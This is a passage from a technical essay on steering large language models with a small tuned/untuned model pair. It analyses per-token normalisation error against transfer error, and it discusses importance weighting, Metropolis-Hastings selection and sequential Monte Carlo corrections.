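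But this setting also keeps the error small by construction. At strengths of 0 and 1, decoding reproduces the untuned and tuned models exactly. When Shi and colleagues put all the weight on one objective, their method reproduces the model tuned for it. Every intermediate strength or weighting therefore lies between two exact points. Up-scaling is exact only at a strength of 0, where it reproduces the large untuned model.

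The forecasts inside the ratio are also more reliable when the models are the same size. At a strength of 1 they are forecasts of the model that S steers, and they lose accuracy only gradually as the strength moves away from 1. A 70B base model may continue a text quite differently from a 7B one, for instance by completing a calculation that the smaller model usually gets wrong. Starting that calculation is then worth more than the small pair's ratio implies. Good results from steering a model with its own ratio can't rule out a large error from steering it with a smaller pair's ratio.

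### A correction that left the programs unchanged

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) compared a per-token sampler with a whole-sequence correction in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*. Their method has a reasoning model write several separate chains of reasoning for a problem, then write one answer that all of them support. At each token of the answer, the method multiplies the probabilities the model assigns after each chain and normalises over the vocabulary. As with steering, the exact target would instead normalise once over complete answers.

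For the correction, they used sequential Monte Carlo, as Chan and colleagues did, with eight weighted answers in parallel. They ran this on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of contest programming problems, with Qwen3-8B and four chains of reasoning per problem.

The sampler discarded and copied answers 2.74 times per problem on average, so the weights did differ, but the final programs hardly changed. Both versions produced usable Python code for 62 problems. The two programs were identical for 41 of these problems and differed only in variable names or imports for another 15. Arzhantsev and colleagues read the remaining six pairs and judged that the two programs in each pair had the same logic.

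This is good evidence that uneven normalisers need not affect the result of a task, but it is limited as evidence about steering. Finding no change in 62 problems is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and eight partial answers give only a rough approximation of the exact target. More importantly, the correction applied only to the final program. By then the model had already generated its reasoning in the ordinary way and made most of the choices that decide success. Chan and colleagues, whose products covered the whole response, found gains from a similar correction.

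### How a small error per token adds up

A bound on the loss would be more general than any single experiment. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) prove one for a simpler kind of steering, which adds the same list of numbers to the logits at every step. The ideal correction depends on the text so far because it includes a look-ahead factor. But if it always equals this list plus a constant shared by all tokens, the steered model matches the ideal model exactly.

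Their bound covers the case where this is nearly true. Let ε be the largest distance, at any step, between the ideal correction and the fixed list, after removing the best shared constant. Distance here means the square root of the summed squared differences over the vocabulary. The proof has four steps:

1. If two sets of logits are at most ε apart, the KL divergence between their next-token distributions is at most ε²/4.
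2. Divergences add up over tokens, so for responses of n tokens the total is at most n · ε²/4.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two models give to any event differ by at most the square root of half the divergence, which is ε · √(n/8).
4. If scores lie in a range of width R, the average scores differ by at most R · ε · √(n/8).

The limit on the loss therefore grows with the square root of the response's length, so it doubles when the response is four times as long. With scores from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.18 for 100 tokens and 0.56 for 1,000. Beyond 3,200 tokens it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, and is no longer informative.

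None of these steps requires the correction to be fixed, so the same proof applies to S and G. The gap between their logits is log F, and ε measures how much log F differs between candidate tokens. In the original two-token example, only the first step has an error, with a distance of 1.07. The first part of the proof bounds the divergence at 0.29 nats, close to the actual 0.26.

For a real model the bound is much looser, because the distance counts every token in the vocabulary equally, even improbable ones. If log F is off by 0.01 in either direction for each of 128,000 tokens, ε is about 3.6 and the bound is useless from the first token. A better measure weights tokens by their probability. When the errors are small, the divergence at each step is about half the variance of log F over tokens drawn from S. A standard deviation of 0.01 would then add 0.05 nats over 1,000 tokens, which limits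 the loss to about 0.16 on a score from 0 to 1. Whether S is good enough thus depends on how much log F varies among plausible tokens, and the theorem assumes that this variation is limited.

The experiments with fixed lists suggest that the ideal correction varies with context. The best list raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the MATH benchmark from 30.3% to 33.1%, but fine-tuning did better. Cohen and colleagues found that the list mainly promoted formatting and stopping, and could not supply the reasoning for a particular problem. A tuned-to-untuned ratio changes with the text, so S is much less restricted.

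### When the whole-response target gives worse answers

Searching more extensively for a high-scoring response can produce worse responses, even when S, G and T are the same distribution. Rafailov and colleagues used beam search to find more probable summaries under their tuned Pythia model. Using five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over ordinary decoding, but with more beams the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

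Power sampling, which sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, has a different weakness. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) studied its effect when users draw several responses and take the most common answer. In one representative setting, power sampling raised the average probability of a correct response from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's average lead over the most likely wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

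Raising the probability of each solution to a power and renormalising can make a single response more likely to be right but a vote among many responses more likely to be wrong. In an invented example, a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, 19% through one solution and 21% through 21 rarer ones. It gives a certain wrong answer 20% of the time, always through the same solution, and the remaining 40% is spread over 40 other wrong answers. Raising each solution's probability to the fourth power and renormalising almost eliminates the rare solutions, so the correct answer rises to 45% and the most common wrong answer rises to 55%.

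The same exponent also has very different effects on different problems. Yang and colleagues show that, for exponents just above 1, the change in the distribution is proportional to the variance of the responses' log-probabilities. Sharpening therefore changes little when responses have similar probabilities, but it can concentrate almost all the probability on one response when they differ widely.

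Yang and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on code, mathematics and physics. For each problem, they drew eight ordinary responses and chose an answer either by equal votes or by votes weighted as power sampling would weight them, with an exponent of 4. The weighted votes did worse than equal votes in seven of nine comparisons, and in the worst case accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 34.1% to 15.7%. But they did better than taking the first response in seven of nine. The weighting therefore mostly harmed the consensus, which matters less for a benchmark that scores one response per question. When they replaced the raw probabilities with ranks and capped the weight of the top responses, the largest loss against equal votes shrank to one percentage point.

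Power sampling can also do worse than plain sampling on single responses. Arzhantsev and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-1.7B, a model already trained to reason, and it scored 76.2% on MATH-500, against 80.6% for plain sampling. Their own per-token method scored over 90%, and a simple vote among 32 responses scored 92.0%. Both drew many chains of reasoning per problem, so the comparison is not at equal compute. Still, their method scored higher than power sampling while sampling less carefully from a better target.

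The steering target G weights responses by the small models' ratio, not by the responses' own probability, so these failures don't carry over directly. But the log-ratio of a whole response is a sum over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it can vary as widely as the log-probability. G may then put most of its probability on the few responses with the highest ratios. Sampling from G more accurately would help only if those responses are better.

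## The view that the small models' ratio is the limit

Sampling from G more accurately can't help much if G is a poor copy of the directly tuned model. Fine-tuning may teach a large model things that it doesn't teach a small one. The small models' ratio would then lack them, and steering would fall short of direct tuning even with the look-ahead factor F restored. On this view, transfer error explains most of the reported gaps.

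Mitchell and colleagues interpret their own results in line with this view. They say that knowledge grows with the scale of pre-training and helpfulness with the scale of fine-tuning. If they are right, up-scaling achieved only 30% of the possible gain in helpfulness because a 7B model learns less from fine-tuning than a 70B model does.

### The same step in two directions

Up-scaling and down-scaling both normalise at every token, yet down-scaling achieved 73% of the possible gain. This is some evidence that normalisation isn't what damaged helpfulness in up-scaling, but it isn't conclusive, because the normalisation error depends on which model serves as the base and so can differ between the two directions.

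In the two-token example, the large untuned model reaches the good ending *x* 90% of the time after *a* and 10% after *b*, while the small untuned model reaches it half the time after either. Suppose the directly tuned large model is identical to the up-scaling target, so there is no transfer error. Down-scaling then applies the ratio of the tuned to the untuned large model to the small base model, and its exact target is the small tuned model.

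| | Responses opening with *a* | Responses ending in *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Up-scaling, exact target | 82% | 90% |
| Up-scaling, token by token | 50% | 74.4% |
| Down-scaling, exact target | 50% | 90% |
| Down-scaling, token by token | 82% | 90% |

Up-scaling and down-scaling both get the openings wrong. In up-scaling this also makes the endings worse, because the large base model rarely reaches *x* after *b*. In down-scaling it doesn't, because the small base model lacks this tendency. A benchmark that scored only the endings would show a loss of 15.6 points in up-scaling and none in down-scaling, although the ratios are perfect in both. Opposite profiles therefore don't prove that the ratio is the cause.

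Adding the up-scaled and down-scaled scores gives a better check. Mitchell and colleagues set the small tuned model at 0 and the large one at 1. If helpfulness were the sum of one contribution from the scale of pre-training and another from the scale of tuning, the two scores would add up to 1. A loss from sampling token by token, in either up-scaling or down-scaling, would pull the sum below 1. The check works in the two-token example, where the steered models total 164.4 points and the tuned models total 180.

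In the six helpfulness comparisons, the sums range from 0.92 to 1.22 and average 1.03. In the four factuality comparisons with Llama models, they range from 0.98 to 1.44. The two factuality comparisons with Falcon give sums far below 1, but the researchers ran those down-scaled models at reduced precision. The Llama results and Falcon's helpfulness scores show no sign of a large loss from the sampler, which favours the scale explanation. This inference from the published scores assumes that the two contributions simply add, and a benefit from combining models or noise in GPT-4's judgements could hide a loss.

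### What the ratio promotes

Liu and colleagues, who introduced proxy-tuning, looked at which tokens steering affects most in the 13B model's answers to TruthfulQA, considering only tokens that appeared at least 100 times. The ten whose probability rose most were "Here", "Additionally", "There", "While", "several", "It", "provide", "respect", "common" and "personal". They typically appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". In arithmetic, steering raised probabilities more than twice as much where the model sets up a calculation as where it writes the result. Liu and colleagues take both findings as evidence that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style, not knowledge.

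The arithmetic result has another possible explanation. After "16 − 3 =", the untuned model probably already gives "13" a high probability, so steering can't raise it much. A small rise there doesn't show that the ratio lacks information about arithmetic.

Other work also finds that tuning changes style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the simplest part of what a tuned chat model has learned. To imitate the chat model's output, the method trains an addition to the base model's last layer, which converts the model's internal state into logits, and leaves the inner layers unchanged. The tokens this addition shifts are mainly stylistic words.

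If the ratio contains mostly style, the low helpfulness scores are harder to explain. Phrases like "Here are some" should be easy to transfer from a 7B model to a 70B one. If style is also most of what chat tuning adds, up-scaling should do well on helpfulness, but that is where it does worst. The scale explanation works only if helpfulness also depends on something that large models learn better from tuning, such as choosing what to include in an answer. Liu and colleagues examined only the 7B pair's ratio, so their token analysis can't show this. Comparing that ratio with the ratio of the 70B chat model to its own base model would show what the small pair lacks.

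In one sample output, the training data's style transferred without correct reasoning. The 7B model trained on GSM word problems steered the 13B base model through a question about selling a duck owner's leftover eggs. The steered model reproduced the training data's angle brackets and hash signs perfectly, but it multiplied the four eggs used for baking by seven, subtracted 28 from 13 to get 15, and answered $30. The correct answer is $18, which the same base model reached when steered by the chat pair. This question is the first in the dataset and was not selected for its error, but it is only one case.

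The ratio also reflects the subject matter of the tuning data, not just its style. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the logits of tuned and untuned models on ordinary web text unrelated to the tuning. At each position they listed the tokens whose logits had risen most, then counted how often each token made the list. The tokens listed most often tended to reveal the subject of the tuning data, even when the developers had mixed in twice as much general text as tuning text. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. Sorting its logit changes produced one group of baking words, one related to code, and one of word fragments in capitals from the headings of the training documents.

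A ratio borrowed from small models can carry over the subject matter of the tuning data and even incidental details of its layout. These changes may have little effect on the generated text, because a token's logit can rise a lot while its probability stays very low. The models in these experiments were also trained much more narrowly than a chat model.

The division between style and knowledge also affects the normalisation error, because a local normaliser differs from 1 only where size and tuning both change the prediction. If tuning affected only stylistic tokens and size affected only factual ones, every normaliser would be 1, S would equal G, and the whole gap would be transfer error. The less the two effects overlap, the stronger the case that the gap comes from the small models' ratio.

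In practice, the two base models can disagree at the same token where tuning changes the prediction. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the model chooses between a place and a date at the same token where it chooses the city. Mitchell and colleagues show an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, where the up-scaled model's predictions differ sharply from the small tuned model's at only a few tokens, including a digit in the calorie count. The two base models must disagree at that digit, and the normaliser differs from 1 if tuning also changed the prediction there. Helpful answers may contain many such tokens, for instance where a model decides whether to commit to a fact or add a warning.

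### Knowledge that direct tuning may damage

Transfer error can also help the steered model. On open-ended TruthfulQA, the steered 70B model beat the 70B chat model. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights, which steering does not do, can damage what it learned in pre-training. If so, the directly tuned model would be a flawed standard, and imitating it perfectly would lower the steered model's score.

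Their comparison with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) supports this for trivia. LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, scored much higher than full fine-tuning on TriviaQA.

| Model and test | Untuned | Steered | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, TriviaQA | 36.8 | 55.9 | 66.0 | 59.5 |
| 70B, TriviaQA | 45.2 | 62.7 | 75.3 | 63.1 |
| 13B, GSM | 6.6 | 43.9 | 32.4 | 51.0 |
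| 70B, GSM | 9.6 | 53.9 | 63.0 | 67.9 |

On TriviaQA, the fully fine-tuned 70B model scored at least 12 points lower than the same model tuned with LoRA, a gentler method. Steering closed 98% of the gap to full fine-tuning at 70B and 84% at 13B, but only 58% and 65% of the gap to LoRA. Trivia answers are only a few tokens long, so the normalisation error has little room to build up. The ratio is a more likely cause of the remaining 12.6-point gap to LoRA at 70B, particularly since it came from a 7B model that was also fully fine-tuned and may have lost knowledge in the same way. A ratio from a small model tuned with LoRA would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

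Full fine-tuning isn't harmful in general, since it did better than LoRA on GSM at both model sizes. Liu and colleagues suspect that LoRA works best when the tuning data resembles what the model already writes, as short trivia answers do.

Style seems to explain the gain on TruthfulQA at least as well as preserved knowledge does. Steering most strongly promoted tokens that reject a question's premise or decline to answer, which helps a model avoid false statements. Truthfulness also kept rising as the strength α went from 0.2 to 2.0. A higher α moves the model further from its untuned predictions, so if the gain came from preserving those predictions, we would expect it to shrink at some point. On the multiple-choice version, where a cautious style doesn't help, the steered model did worse than the chat model.

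### Answers of a single letter

The GPT-3.5 experiment has no normalisation error, because S and G are identical when the answer is a single token. Liu and colleagues wanted to update GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, with more recent news. They retrieved 10 articles for each question and trained Llama 2 7B further on all the articles. This raised the small model's accuracy by 8.8 points, from 28.4% to 37.2%. Applying its ratio to the four answer letters raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.3 points, from 54.2% to 56.5%.

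Token-by-token normalisation can't explain why the gain shrank. Transfer error could, but GPT-3.5 may also have already known, or been able to guess, many of the answers that the small model learned. There is no directly tuned GPT-3.5 for comparison, so we don't know how much it could have gained. The researchers could also see only its five most probable tokens, so steering couldn't promote a letter outside that list.

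The size of the ratio probably matters as well. Suppose training raises the small model's probability for the right letter from 0.25 to 0.40 and lowers each of the others to 0.20. The ratio then favours the right letter by a factor of two. That is enough to correct the small model, which started with equal probabilities, but it corrects GPT-3.5 only if the most probable wrong letter is less than twice as probable as the right one. A large model trained on the same articles would probably learn the facts more firmly and change its probabilities by more. If so, the transfer error here is simply that the small models' ratio favours the right letter by too little.

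On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the steered 70B model scored 9.1 points lower than the directly tuned chat model, a difference of about 74 questions. This difference is nearly four times its standard error if we treat the two results as independent.

But this isn't strictly a one-token test, because a model could write a line break before the letter and an explanation after it. Each model wrote its answer by greedy decoding after the words "The answer is:". Liu and colleagues then skipped any leading spaces or line breaks and took the first character as the choice. They chose not to compare the letters' probabilities because models can express the same choice in different ways.

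The definition of G depends on whether the target includes text after the letter. If the target covers only the letter, and no other token comes first, S samples it exactly and the whole 9.1 points is transfer error. If the target covers complete responses, F may still differ between the letters, because the large model may continue differently after each. In either case almost no steered text precedes the choice, so the shortfall can't come from a series of earlier mistakes. This is good evidence that the ratio is the limit, though not proof.

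Part of that transfer error may come from the system message that only the chat models received. Liu and colleagues say the message dramatically improved the chat models' performance. The ratio includes the message's effect on a 7B model, which may be weaker than its effect on a 70B model.

### Changing only the small models

Another way to test the ratio is to change the small pair while keeping the large model and the sampler fixed. When Ouyang and colleagues did this with their mathematical reasoning models, larger pairs closed more of the gap for the 32B model. The 7B pair closed 63% of the gap for the 32B model and 84% for a 14B model. Steering seems to work well when the large model is about twice the size of the pair and less well when it is more than four times as large. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that too large a difference in capability hinders the transfer.

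Larger pairs should close more of the gap under both explanations, so this is weaker evidence for transfer error than it looks. A larger pair also reduces the normalisation error. As the small untuned model U becomes more like the large one, B, the ratio B/U moves closer to 1 at most tokens, and so do the local normalisers. If U and B were identical, S would match G exactly.

In the same paper, Ouyang and colleagues also examined the ratio more directly. They took the directly tuned 32B model's solutions to 50 problems and fed them through tuned and untuned models of each size. At every token they computed how tuning had changed the logits, then compared the changes between sizes using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Pairs of sizes whose changes were more similar also closed more of the gap.

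We would expect this correlation if transfer error were the limit. But similarity rises as the sizes get closer, and other things that depend on size change too. Cosine similarity also does not measure how large a change is, and gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, including the thousands that have almost no chance of appearing.

On the directly tuned model's own solutions, the untuned 32B model's most probable token already matched the next token in the text 95.2% of the time. Steering raised this to 96.4%, which removed about a quarter of the disagreements. Both models were given the same preceding text at each step, so the steered model's own earlier tokens can't explain the remaining disagreements. These could come from the borrowed ratio or the missing look-ahead factor, and some may be near-ties that don't affect the solution.

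Zhang and colleagues gave their 1.5B reasoning model extra training to try to improve the ratio itself. They attributed part of the gap to a mismatch between this model and the 32B model it was steering. The correct solution came from the large model in some of the 10,000 training pairs and from the small model in the rest. They wanted the small model to correct the large model's mistakes without disturbing what the large model already did well.

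The training raised the average share of the gap closed from 30% to 34%, but other versions of it lowered scores. On the AMC competition problems, steering scored 62.2% without the extra training, 63.7% with the full mixture, and 57.2% or less with either type of pair alone. Training only on correct solutions, without comparing them with incorrect ones, gave between 44.7% and 60.9%, depending on which model had written them. So either the mismatch accounts for little of the gap or this training removes little of the mismatch, and these results don't show which.

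The gain also shrank when Zhang and colleagues transferred reinforcement learning to a large model that could already reason well. Their small model had gained 13.8 points on AIME 2024 and 5.0 points on AIME 2025 from this training, but the small model's ratio added only 1.7 and 2.9 points to the scores of DeepSeek's 32B reasoning model. This resembles the GPT-3.5 result, but the responses here are long, so both errors could contribute.

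Small pairs also seem to transfer some kinds of content better than others. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* uses small pairs to make a large model forget certain news articles. The smallest pairs, including simple models that predict each token from the previous two, worked best for removing text the model could recite word for word. Larger pairs were better for removing its ability to answer questions about the articles, while the simple models mostly helped with questions worded like the articles. A small pair may be good enough to transfer changes in wording but not changes that depend on meaning, roughly as the scale explanation predicts.

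### Code

Code is the clearest case of a large model adding little. The specialised 7B code model usually did better alone than when combined with a larger base model. Combined with the 13B model, it solved 65.7% of CodexEval problems and 42.8% of DS-1000 problems, compared with 68.9% and 53.6% alone.

Liu and colleagues explain this by grouping the terms as T · (B/U). They suggest that B/U, the benefit of larger general pre-training, adds little to a model that has already been trained at length on code.

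The factor B/U corrects mistakes of the small base model that T no longer makes, so it may help little or even do harm. Suppose U gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, B gives it 0.6, and the code model T already gives it 0.9. Tripling the token's weight relative to the others can add at most 0.1 to its probability. At another step, the correct token may be part of a Python idiom that T has learned, with a probability of only 0.02 under U and 0.01 under B. Multiplying by B/U then halves the token's weight.

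The directly tuned 70B code model solved far more CodexEval problems than the steered one, so a large model can learn a great deal from code training that the small pair's ratio doesn't capture. But we would also expect the look-ahead factor to matter for code, because the choice of a loop or data structure constrains the lines that follow, and one wrong token can make a program fail. The steered model's scores are low enough that both explanations could apply, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

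### Noise in the ratio

Mitchell and colleagues tested whether unreliable values of B/U at rare tokens make up-scaling worse. At each step, they used B/U only for the small tuned model's most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their total probability to exceed a threshold, such as 0.95.

| Threshold | Factual errors per response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
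| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

The results are weaker than the mild improvement in factuality and helpfulness that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Helpfulness changed by at most 0.4 points, and factual errors fell slightly at one threshold but rose at the other two. If each setting used one set of 256 prompts, the total went from about 77 errors to about 74, 90 and 89 at the three thresholds. Chance could easily produce differences of that size.

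Noise at unlikely tokens therefore explains little of the gap, at least for Llama 2. The test doesn't show whether the ratio is wrong at likely tokens, or whether tuning a large model would have raised the probability of tokens to which the small tuned model assigns low probability. It doesn't isolate the normalisation error either, because changing B/U also changes the local normalisers.

The small models may also format their output differently from the large model. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* gives the example of a large model that writes stock recommendations as a numbered list. After "1.", the small models' most likely tokens may follow a different layout, such as a ticker symbol instead of a company name. The difference between their logits at that position then provides little information about which company to recommend. If only one small model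 shares the large model's format, the format differences don't cancel and the output can become unstable. This error affects likely tokens, so ignoring the unlikely ones wouldn't remove it.

### A reward trained for reuse

Instead of computing the ratio from two finished models, we can train it directly. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, train one network that assigns a reward r(v | h) to every possible next token. During training, they combine it with the small untuned model to predict the next token with probability

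U(v | h) · exp(r(v | h)) / Σ U(u | h) · exp(r(u | h)).

Training leaves U unchanged and adjusts only the reward network, using the same examples and the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning. To steer another model, the method replaces U with B. If training worked perfectly, exp(r) would equal the usual ratio T/U times a constant for each text, and the constant cancels. The training target is therefore the same ratio, but steering needs one extra model instead of two. When a 7B model steered Llama 2 13B, each token took 27.8 milliseconds, compared with 39.8 for emulated fine-tuning and 26.0 without steering.

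The paper also gives a bound on how much the predictions change when B replaces U. Let ε be the KL divergence between the two base models' next-token predictions, averaged under U. Let C be the largest value of exp(r) divided by its average under U. The divergence between the two steered predictions is then at most of order √ε. The proof has three steps:

1. The log-ratio of the two steered predictions is log(U/B) plus the logarithm of the ratio of their normalisers.
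2. The first part is small on average if U and B are close, because the reward can increase a token's weight by a factor of at most C.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the total difference between U and B is at most of order √ε, so the normalisers differ by at most C times an amount of that order.

(In the second step, the published proof overlooks tokens for which log(U/B) is negative. Allowing for them adds another term of order √ε and doesn't affect the conclusion.)

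With explicit constants, the bound is C · (ε + √(2ε)). In the Yo-Yo Ma example, ε is 0.23 and C is 1.8, so the bound is 1.62 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.38. For real models C can be much larger. If tuning raises a formatting token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9, C is 900 and the bound is not useful in practice unless the base models are almost identical.

More importantly, the bound measures the distance from the small tuned model, not from the directly tuned large model. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the steered prediction differs from the small model's because the large model predicts the right city, and the bound counts this improvement as a deviation. The bound guarantees similar behaviour when the base models are similar, which is when up-scaling helps least, and it does not limit transfer error.

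In the language experiments, Chijiwa and colleagues tuned models of different sizes on the same set of instructions and tested them on school mathematics and on following precise instructions. The explicit reward, which is learned in one piece, had similar accuracy to emulated fine-tuning, which subtracts one small model's predictions from another's. This suggests that little is lost by the subtraction. But both methods learn from a small model and normalise at every token, so we can't tell from their similar scores whether the small model or the per-token normalisation is the main limit.

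The method was also tested on image classifiers. A classifier chooses a single label, so any shortfall against a directly tuned classifier in these tests has to be transfer error. With a reward trained using one image model, switching to stronger models still improved the results. In one analysis, a penalty that made the reward less decisive also made it less accurate when used alone, but the combined classifier did no worse and sometimes did better. The small model's own accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to how well its tuning will transfer.

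However, a small model has to learn something during tuning before there is anything to transfer. On HumanEval, the explicit reward improved larger Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. But the Falcon 3 1B model had barely improved at programming during tuning, and applying its reward lowered the 7B and 10B models' scores below their untuned levels. Chijiwa and colleagues believe this reward acted as noise.

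## How the error can be measured and corrected

Measuring the normalisation error requires no extra model and almost no extra computation. The per-token sampler S divides by a local normaliser Z_t at every token, so a response's probability under the sequence-level target G is Z_1 · … · Z_n / Z times its probability under S, where Z is the same for all responses to the prompt. We draw responses from S, record log Z_t at each token and add up the values for each response. The exponential of that sum is the response's importance weight, up to the constant factor 1/Z.

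The recording has one trap. The softmax of b + t − u gives the right next-token probabilities, but the sum inside it isn't Z_t, because each model's logits contain an arbitrary constant. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, give the correction for weighted products of models. The same algebra for steering at a strength of 1 gives

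log Z_t = L(b + t − u) − L(b) − L(t) + L(u),

where L is the logarithm of the summed exponentials over the vocabulary. If the sampler also lowers the temperature or drops unlikely tokens, the weights must include those changes. Greedy decoding draws no samples, so these weights can't correct it.

A plain average over a set of responses then estimates the score under S, and an importance-weighted average over the same set estimates the score under G. In the two-token example, suppose that four of eight samples open with *a* and four with *b*. Each sample that opens with *a* has a weight of 1.64, and each that opens with *b* has a weight of 0.36. The weights add up to 8, and the samples that open with *a* account for 6.56 of that, or 82%, which is the share G gives them.

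We can also use the weights to estimate the divergence KL(S ‖ G), by subtracting the average log-weight from the logarithm of the average weight. For these eight samples the estimate is 0.26 nats, which is the true value. With real models the estimate tends to be too low, because a small sample often misses the rare responses with very high weights. Zhao and colleagues show how to bound log Z from above as well, but their method needs at least one exact sample from the target, which we don't have for G. We can therefore use the weights to detect a large normalisation error, but not to prove that the error is small.

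### Effective sample size

If a few responses have most of the weight, the weighted average depends mainly on those few. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

(w_1 + … + w_N)² / (w_1² + … + w_N²),

where w_i is the importance weight of sample i. It equals N when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single response dominates. For the eight samples above it is 64/11.28, or 5.7.

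Long responses are much harder to correct. Suppose log Z_t varies independently from token to token with a variance of 0.01, so that Z_t typically varies by about 10%. For responses of T tokens, the log-weights are then roughly normal with variance 0.01T, and the effective sample size is about e^(−0.01T) times the number of responses sampled.

| Response length | Effective fraction | Samples needed for an effective size of 10 |
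|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 61% | 16 |
| 200 tokens | 13.5% | 74 |
| 500 tokens | 0.7% | about 1,500 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.005% | about 220,000 |

The result depends heavily on the assumed variance of 0.01. With a variance of 0.001, the effective fraction at 500 tokens would still be 61%. High and low normalisers can offset each other within a response, but the deviations can also reinforce each other and make the total vary more than the table assumes.

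Kurennoy and colleagues combined two versions of the small model Gemma 4 E2B, one tuned to answer GSM8K arithmetic problems accurately and the other to answer them briefly. The average divergence between the per-token sampler and the whole-response product was 0.0013 nats over the next four tokens from the middle of a solution, but at least 1.6 nats over complete responses. The four-token test allowed only the eight most likely tokens at each step, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference is far too large for response length alone to explain easily, so a check on short stretches of text could miss most of the error.

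### Choosing one corrected response

A weighted average is enough for a benchmark, but a user wants one response. The simplest method is to draw several responses from S and pick one with probability proportional to its weight. Kurennoy and colleagues analyse an alternative, the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which starts with the first response and compares each later one with the current choice. If the new response has a higher weight, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, it does so with probability equal to its weight divided by the current response's weight.

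They prove that, for any number of samples, this rule's output is at least as close to the target as the weighted draw's. With two samples in the two-token example, the weighted draw opens with *a* 66% of the time and Metropolis–Hastings does so 69.5% of the time, compared with 50% for S and 82% for G.

Neither rule can return a response that was not sampled from S. Kurennoy and colleagues also prove that this limits every method that picks from a finite set of complete responses, even one that knows both distributions perfectly. The number of samples must grow exponentially with the divergence KL(G ‖ S), which is 0.22 nats in the two-token example. Responses made of ten independent rounds of that example need about 9 samples, and fifty rounds need about 65,000. With many rounds, even this number of samples leaves an output distribution that differs from G by about 0.5 on a scale where 1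 means no overlap.

On GSM8K, choosing from three samples with Metropolis–Hastings raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points, and choosing from 17 raised it by 1.1 to 1.3 points. A divergence of more than a nat would have allowed a far larger change in accuracy. A plain majority vote over the 17 answers beat Metropolis–Hastings by another 1.2 to 1.6 points.

The same correction was less useful in dialogue, where Kurennoy and colleagues combined a model tuned for helpfulness with one tuned for harmlessness. The correction made responses slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful, as scored by the two reward models. The weighted sum of the two scores, which combining the models was meant to increase, fell at two of the three weightings and didn't clearly change at the other.

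### Sequential Monte Carlo

Weighting complete responses wastes work, because most of the samples turn out to have low weights. Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the text while the model is still writing it. It keeps N partial responses, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. **Extend.** Draw the next token of each partial response from S.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply the weight of each partial response by its local normaliser Z_t.
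3. **Resample.** If the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold, draw N partial responses from the current set with probabilities proportional to their weights, then make all the weights equal. Responses with high weights tend to be copied, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

When every response is complete, the method picks one in proportion to its weight. As N grows, the output approaches G.

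With a single particle, the output is an ordinary draw from S. Sampling text with emulated fine-tuning or proxy-tuning is therefore sequential Monte Carlo with N = 1, and any gain from a larger N measures how much is lost by normalising at each token.

Z_t depends only on the text before the new token, so the method can also reweight and resample before it draws that token. In the two-token example, four of eight particles open with *a* and four with *b*. Resampling in proportion to the second normaliser leaves on average 6.6 copies of *a* and 1.4 of *b*, and each copy then draws its own ending. This removes most of the bad *b* openings before the model uses any compute to finish them.

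Resampling can also do harm, because the weights of partial responses don't account for later normalisers. In the earlier example, the second and third normalisers are 2 and 1 after *a*, but 1 and 2 after *b*. The complete responses all have the same weight, so S needs no correction, but resampling by the second normaliser favours *a* by two to one. The third normaliser corrects this on average, but with only a few particles, resampling may already have removed every copy of *b*.

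Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, applied the method to power sampling, which raises the probability of whole responses to a power. Low-temperature sampling plays the part of S here. They prove that it is the best way to draw the next token without looking ahead, because the correction at each step then doesn't depend on which token comes up. Using Qwen2.5 7B and a power of 4, they compared the two on four benchmarks:

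| Benchmark | Low temperature | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 62.8 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 84.8 |
| GPQA | 29.3 | 33.3 |
| HumanEval | 72.0 | 78.1 |

These gains of 4 to 9 points show that the correction can matter for responses of realistic length. It would probably add less to steering, where the normalisers are likely to be less uneven.

To keep the weights from diverging early, Azizi and colleagues raise the power gradually over the first tokens and adjust the weights so that the final target stays the same. The equivalent for steering would raise the strength from 0 to 1. This would probably work badly, because Liu and colleagues found that steering changes the large model's choices most often in the first tokens. The particles would start as unsteered text, and few of them might resemble the beginning of a helpful answer.

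### Learning to look ahead

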